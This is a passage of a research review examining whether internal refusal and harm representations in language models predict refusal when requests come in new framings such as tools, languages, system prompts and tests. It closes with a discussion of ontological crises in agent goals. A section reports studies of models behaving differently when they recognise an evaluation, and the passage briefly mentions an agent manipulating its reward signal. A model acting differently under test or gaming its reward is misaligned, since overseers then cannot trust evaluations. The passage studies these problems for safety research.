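| Gemma-4-31B | 0.22 | 1.5 | 28.8 | 3 |
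| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 1.5 | 89.8 | 8 |

| Model (Gupta and colleagues) | Cosine | Rank | Conditioned divergence (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 5 | 13.2 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 4 | 28.7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 3 | 51.9 | 5 |
| Command-R-7B | 0.39 | 2 | 9.8 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.21 | 1 | 22.9 | 3 |

With $d_i$ as the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ as the number of models, the rank correlation is

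$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared rank differences add up to 84.5 for the eight models, which gives a correlation of −0.01 after a small adjustment for the tie. For the five models they add up to 18, which gives a correlation of 0.10. The hypothesis predicts a clearly negative correlation, which neither set of models shows.

This is too few models to establish much. An approximate 95% interval around the correlation of −0.01 runs from −0.7 to 0.7, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible. With five models, even a correlation of 0.9 would be weak evidence, because 10 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative.

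The correlation of −0.01 across eight models also depends heavily on two of them. Without Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, it rises to 0.94, which would mean that models with more similar directions lose *more* of their refusals. There is no good reason to drop Llama, and dropping models after seeing the result is bad practice, but the change shows that the −0.01 is fragile.

Other measures of similarity from the same eight models predict the fall in refusal no better. The AUROC of the chat direction on tool prompts has a rank correlation of 0.38 with the fall, whereas the correlation would be negative if models with more similar representations kept refusing more. The similarity between neurons' contributions in the two settings has a rank correlation of −0.22, which has the expected sign but is well within the range of chance.

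Comparing models in this way has another weakness: the same cosine can mean different things in different models. Comparing many framings within one model would avoid this problem. Studies of different languages come closest to doing so, but their results are mixed. Of Ivanova's three low-resource languages, only Belarusian had a direction close to the English one, and the model refused far more often in Belarusian than in the other two. But Wang and colleagues found that Yoruba's direction was nearly parallel to the English one in models that seldom refused in Yoruba. Oppong and colleagues measured geometry without having the models write answers, so their study can't show whether similar directions predict similar behaviour.

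### Similar geometry and opposite behaviour

A comparison of two small models gives a more direct counterexample. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted directions for 21 emotional states, such as calm, guilty and hostile, from short passages of prose. Jeong then measured how similar each pair of emotions was within each model and checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order.

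Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But on a separate test of temperament, they scored at opposite ends of two measures of compliance. Qwen backed down more easily on its factual claims, while Llama followed procedures more consistently.

Jeong concludes that the behavioural difference arises after the shared emotion representation. That goes a little far, because the study doesn't show that emotion directions influence these kinds of compliance at all. A safer conclusion is that similarity in one representation predicts nothing about behaviour that doesn't depend on it.

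Similarity scores in the study also depended heavily on the method. When Jeong compared emotion directions taken from text given to Mistral 7B with directions taken from text it generated, the correlation was only 0.09, lower than the correlation between two different models.

### How a threshold breaks the link

Even a representation that does drive refusal can stay the same while refusals disappear. Let $h$ be the harm that the model reads in a request, $t$ the refusal threshold and $s$ a number that sets how gradually refusal rises around the threshold. A simple model of refusal is

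$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{h-t}{s}\right)}$$

If $s = 0.5$ and a request has $h = 2$, a threshold of 0.5 gives an exponent of −3, and the model refuses 95% of the time. A threshold of 2.5 gives an exponent of 1, and the model refuses 27% of the time. The harm reading is the same in both cases, so comparing harm representations could not reveal the difference in refusal rates.

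The cosine can still affect $h$ in this model. Suppose that later layers read harm only along the chat direction, and that harmful requests in the new framing lie 4 units from harmless ones. The reading, measured from the harmless average, is then $h = 4\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two framings' directions.

| Cosine | Harm reading $h$ | Refusal with $t = 0.5$ | Refusal with $t = 2.5$ |
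|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 95% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |

Similarity predicts refusal perfectly within either threshold column but not across the two, since a cosine of 1.0 with the high threshold gives the same refusal rate as a cosine of 0.5 with the low one. If models differ in how far tools raise their thresholds, as the eight in Rodríguez and colleagues' study do, a comparison between models could easily miss a real effect of the cosine. Rodríguez and colleagues report that models with smaller threshold shifts refused more with tools, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because they estimated the thresholds from the refusals.

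In both the formula and Rodríguez and colleagues' data, a higher threshold mostly affects requests that the model represents as less harmful. A safety test made up of flagrantly harmful requests could therefore miss most of the change.

The choice of layer can also weaken the link between shared representation and behaviour. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that languages share safety features most in the middle layers, but the safety signal is strongest in other layers. A high cosine similarity in the middle layers may therefore be weak evidence about the layers where harm and harmlessness are easiest to tell apart.

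### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities using behaviour alone. Psychologists developed it for observers who must report a faint signal, and who may report more signals either because they perceive better or because they say "yes" more readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusal. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

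$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

As before, a higher $d'$ means better separation, while a lower criterion, $c$, means that the model refuses more of everything.

Researchers gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail. The priority in the prompt affected the criterion far more than discrimination, with partial eta-squared values of 0.286 and 0.080. Partial eta-squared measures how much variation a factor accounts for after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

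The average criterion was 0.302 when prompts put refusal first and 0.553 when they put answering first, and it was lower with refusal first in all 13 models. At a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, switching from answering first to refusal first would raise refusal of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusal of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made models more likely to refuse, with no reliable change in $d'$.

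This fits the threshold account. But a system prompt that tells a model to put refusal first instructs it to lower its threshold, so we should expect the criterion to move. Translating a request or adding a tool gives no such instruction, so the result may not apply to those changes. $d'$ also describes only what models did, so it can't show whether they recognised harm internally.

The labels have problems too. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to classify answers without showing it the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final label on 69% of the 105 answers checked. They also counted clarifying questions, roughly a third of all answers, as non-refusals. A model that replaced refusals with questions would therefore appear less willing to refuse, even if it had not become more harmful. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, but the main contrast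 held when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

### Predicting one answer and predicting a new setting

Within a given setting, the harm projection and a model's position on the Assistant Axis both still help predict which responses will be harmful.

A shared representation doesn't necessarily predict whether behaviour will persist in another setting. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the harm projection ranked tool prompts about equally well in Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, yet Qwen's conditioned divergence was about four times Gemma's. A developer therefore can't infer from a good ranking how many requests will cross the threshold.

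Behaviour in the old setting doesn't reliably predict behaviour in the new one either. In Rodríguez and colleagues' data, the models' ranking by refusal in chat correlates only weakly with their ranking when they have tools.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the link more directly than any of the refusal studies. They asked whether internal features could predict when Llama-3-8B would answer correctly after a change of wording, language, format or examples. Their study stands out because it compared features that only correlate with correct answers to features that the model uses to produce them.

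One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier work had found where a model's activations encode the result of comparing the price with each bound. Huang and colleagues copied the value at that location from a new prompt into familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly, then checked whether the answers changed to match the copied value. If they did, the researchers predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly. They call this method *counterfactual simulation*, and they mainly compared it with an ordinary probe on the prompt's last token, trained to predict correctness.

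| Task and change | Probe: before → after | Counterfactual simulation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Price between bounds, new currency format | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Working out which of two people receives an object, names in another language | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The scores are AUROCs for predicting correct answers. On familiar prompts the probe was the better predictor for the price task, and that result gave no sign that it would fail when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in 8 of the 10 changes tested, but did less well where researchers understand the mechanism only partly. On a task about following an instruction to withhold knowledge, its score fell to 0.77 when the prompt was reworded, barely above the 0.74 achieved using the model's own confidence.

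So internal evidence can predict behaviour in a new framing if it concerns a mechanism the model uses and shows that the mechanism still operates there. Even such evidence isn't always enough. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The representation of harm may be similar, since models often represent a request as harmful and then carry it out. Nobody has yet applied counterfactual simulation to refusal, where a correct answer is also harder to define.

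### When the new setting is a test

A safety test is itself a framing, since the same request can come from a benchmark or a real user. If models behave better when they recognise a test, stable behaviour across many tests is weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

Models do carry information about the difference between real use and evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told a model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six open-weight models they studied, the direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, so the separation may partly reflect those differences.

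The internal signal hardly predicted whether a model would say it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. But at least 94% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, which leaves little variation for any signal to predict. Steering the models towards the evaluation side did make them mention tests more often.

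It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stated test awareness made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B carried out instructions more often when its reasoning showed no awareness of a test. Steering that awareness also changed safety behaviour, although *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect varied by model. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

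These findings are easier to reconcile if steering changes more than the model's awareness of being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changes when the model's reasoning mentions a test. Holding these neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated such remarks and lowered refusal, even in answers that would never have mentioned a test. Losing the remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusal. About half came from the change in the neurons' own contribution along the refusal direction.

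An experimenter who turns down "test awareness" in this model is therefore also turning down refusal directly, so steering studies may overstate how much a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. But the remarks and the refusal component together don't explain a good part of the drop, and unspoken awareness may explain some of it. Evaluators already take the problem seriously. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside group declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because it so often said it was being tested.

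### From refusal to values

Refusal is a narrow behaviour, and people usually want to know whether a model's values will hold more generally. Studies of moral judgement across languages give some evidence. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models kept much the same moral priorities in different languages, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88, but judged more leniently in Chinese. This again looks like the threshold model, with the priorities preserved and the severity of judgement shifted. Bilingual people also tend to judge more leniently in a foreign language, so the shift needn't be a defect specific to language models.

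*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), by contrast, looked for moral values that would explain models' decisions consistently across languages and found little sign of a shared structure. Both results can be true, because a ranking of broad priorities may be stable while the link from those priorities to particular decisions is not.

Switching from talking to acting seems to affect a model's behaviour more than switching languages does. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the same model often showed quite different priorities in the two formats. Answers to a values questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to the priorities a model shows when it acts.

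### New words and new concepts

All of these framings redescribe familiar things. Fraud, for example, is the same act in English and Yoruba, and a model has read about it in many forms. A scientific revolution, by contrast, changes which things there are to describe. If a model's values stay the same across languages, is that a reason to expect them to stay the same when its concepts change?

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, posed the problem for an agent with an explicit goal. An *ontology* here is the agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. Suppose an agent schooled in classical physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. Its goal refers to something that its new model of the world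 may not contain. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which keep their meaning whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and an agent that pursues a signal may learn to manipulate the signal instead of making those changes.

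His proposal is to translate the goal. If $U$ assigns a value to each state in the old ontology $O_0$, and $\phi$ maps each state of the new ontology $O_1$ to a probability distribution over old states, the translated value of a new state $x$ is

$$U_1(x) = \sum_{y \in O_0} \phi(y \mid x)\,U(y)$$

De Blanc wants the map $\phi$ between two models to depend only on their structure, not on how anyone labels their states. It should match identical structures exactly and nearly identical ones almost exactly. His algorithm looks for the map that lets each model best predict the other's behaviour.

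He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five. The algorithm matched the ends to the ends, matched the new fourth position to the old third, and split the new middle position about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal has a value of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

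That goal was an easy case. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand at the old third position, one step short of the right-hand end. De Blanc's published map then gives the new fourth position a value of 1 and the middle position a value of about 0.5, even though the original goal didn't cover the middle position. Even a tiny change in the ontology can force a choice that the old values didn't settle.

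Switching to a new language is close to a pure relabelling, the easiest case on de Blanc's list. A value tied to particular words would likely fail when new concepts brought new words, so a model that fails under translation will probably also fail under a conceptual change. Passing rules out dependence on particular words as a source of failure, which gives some reason for optimism.

The optimist can also argue that scientific revolutions preserve more of the old picture than the word "revolution" suggests. De Blanc himself expects two good models of the same reality to resemble each other. Quantum physics has to reproduce the everyday behaviour that classical physics got right, and physicists still define and measure temperature. Some of the framings in these experiments also change more than labels. Languages divide up the world somewhat differently, and a model with a tool can carry out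 an act instead of only describing it. If values held through a series of increasingly large changes, it would be reasonable to expect them to hold through a somewhat larger one.

The sceptic's reply is that translation tests can't distinguish values that agree about everything familiar. Suppose a developer wants a model to have value A. Before testing, the developer thinks it 50% likely that the model's good behaviour depends on surface wording, 25% likely that the model has value A, and 25% likely that it has value B, which matches A in every known case but not in some future ones. A model that depends on wording passes a translation test 20% of the time, and a model with either value passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the probability of A is

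$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.9} \approx 0.41$$

The pass raises the probability of A from 25% to 41%, but it raises the probability of B by the same amount. Passing in a hundred more languages could never take A above 50%, because both values predict the same results.

Something similar happened with the concept of death. For most of human history, a person's heart and brain permanently stopped working within minutes of each other, and the word for death in any language covered both. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible for a heart to keep beating in a body whose brain had permanently failed. Someone who had used "dead" correctly in ten languages still had to decide whether such a patient was dead, and their past consistency did not help them decide.

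Training text contains the same ideas in many languages, so a model can learn that sentences in two languages mean the same thing. No such text exists for a concept that nobody has formed yet. Language models also lack a written-out goal like de Blanc's that could be translated into new concepts. In practice, how a model applied its concept of harm to something new would depend on the harm reading produced by a description of the new thing and the threshold the model then applied to that reading.

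We should want a model's representations to stay stable under new framings before we trust it with new concepts, and today's models often lack that stability. The optimist seems right to treat its absence as a warning, but the sceptic also seems right that having it would settle only part of the question. An experiment could address more of the question by teaching a model an invented concept that splits a familiar one, as ventilators split the concept of death, and then checking how the model applies it. The experimenters would first have to decide which judgements were right. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, and that may be harder than testing the model.
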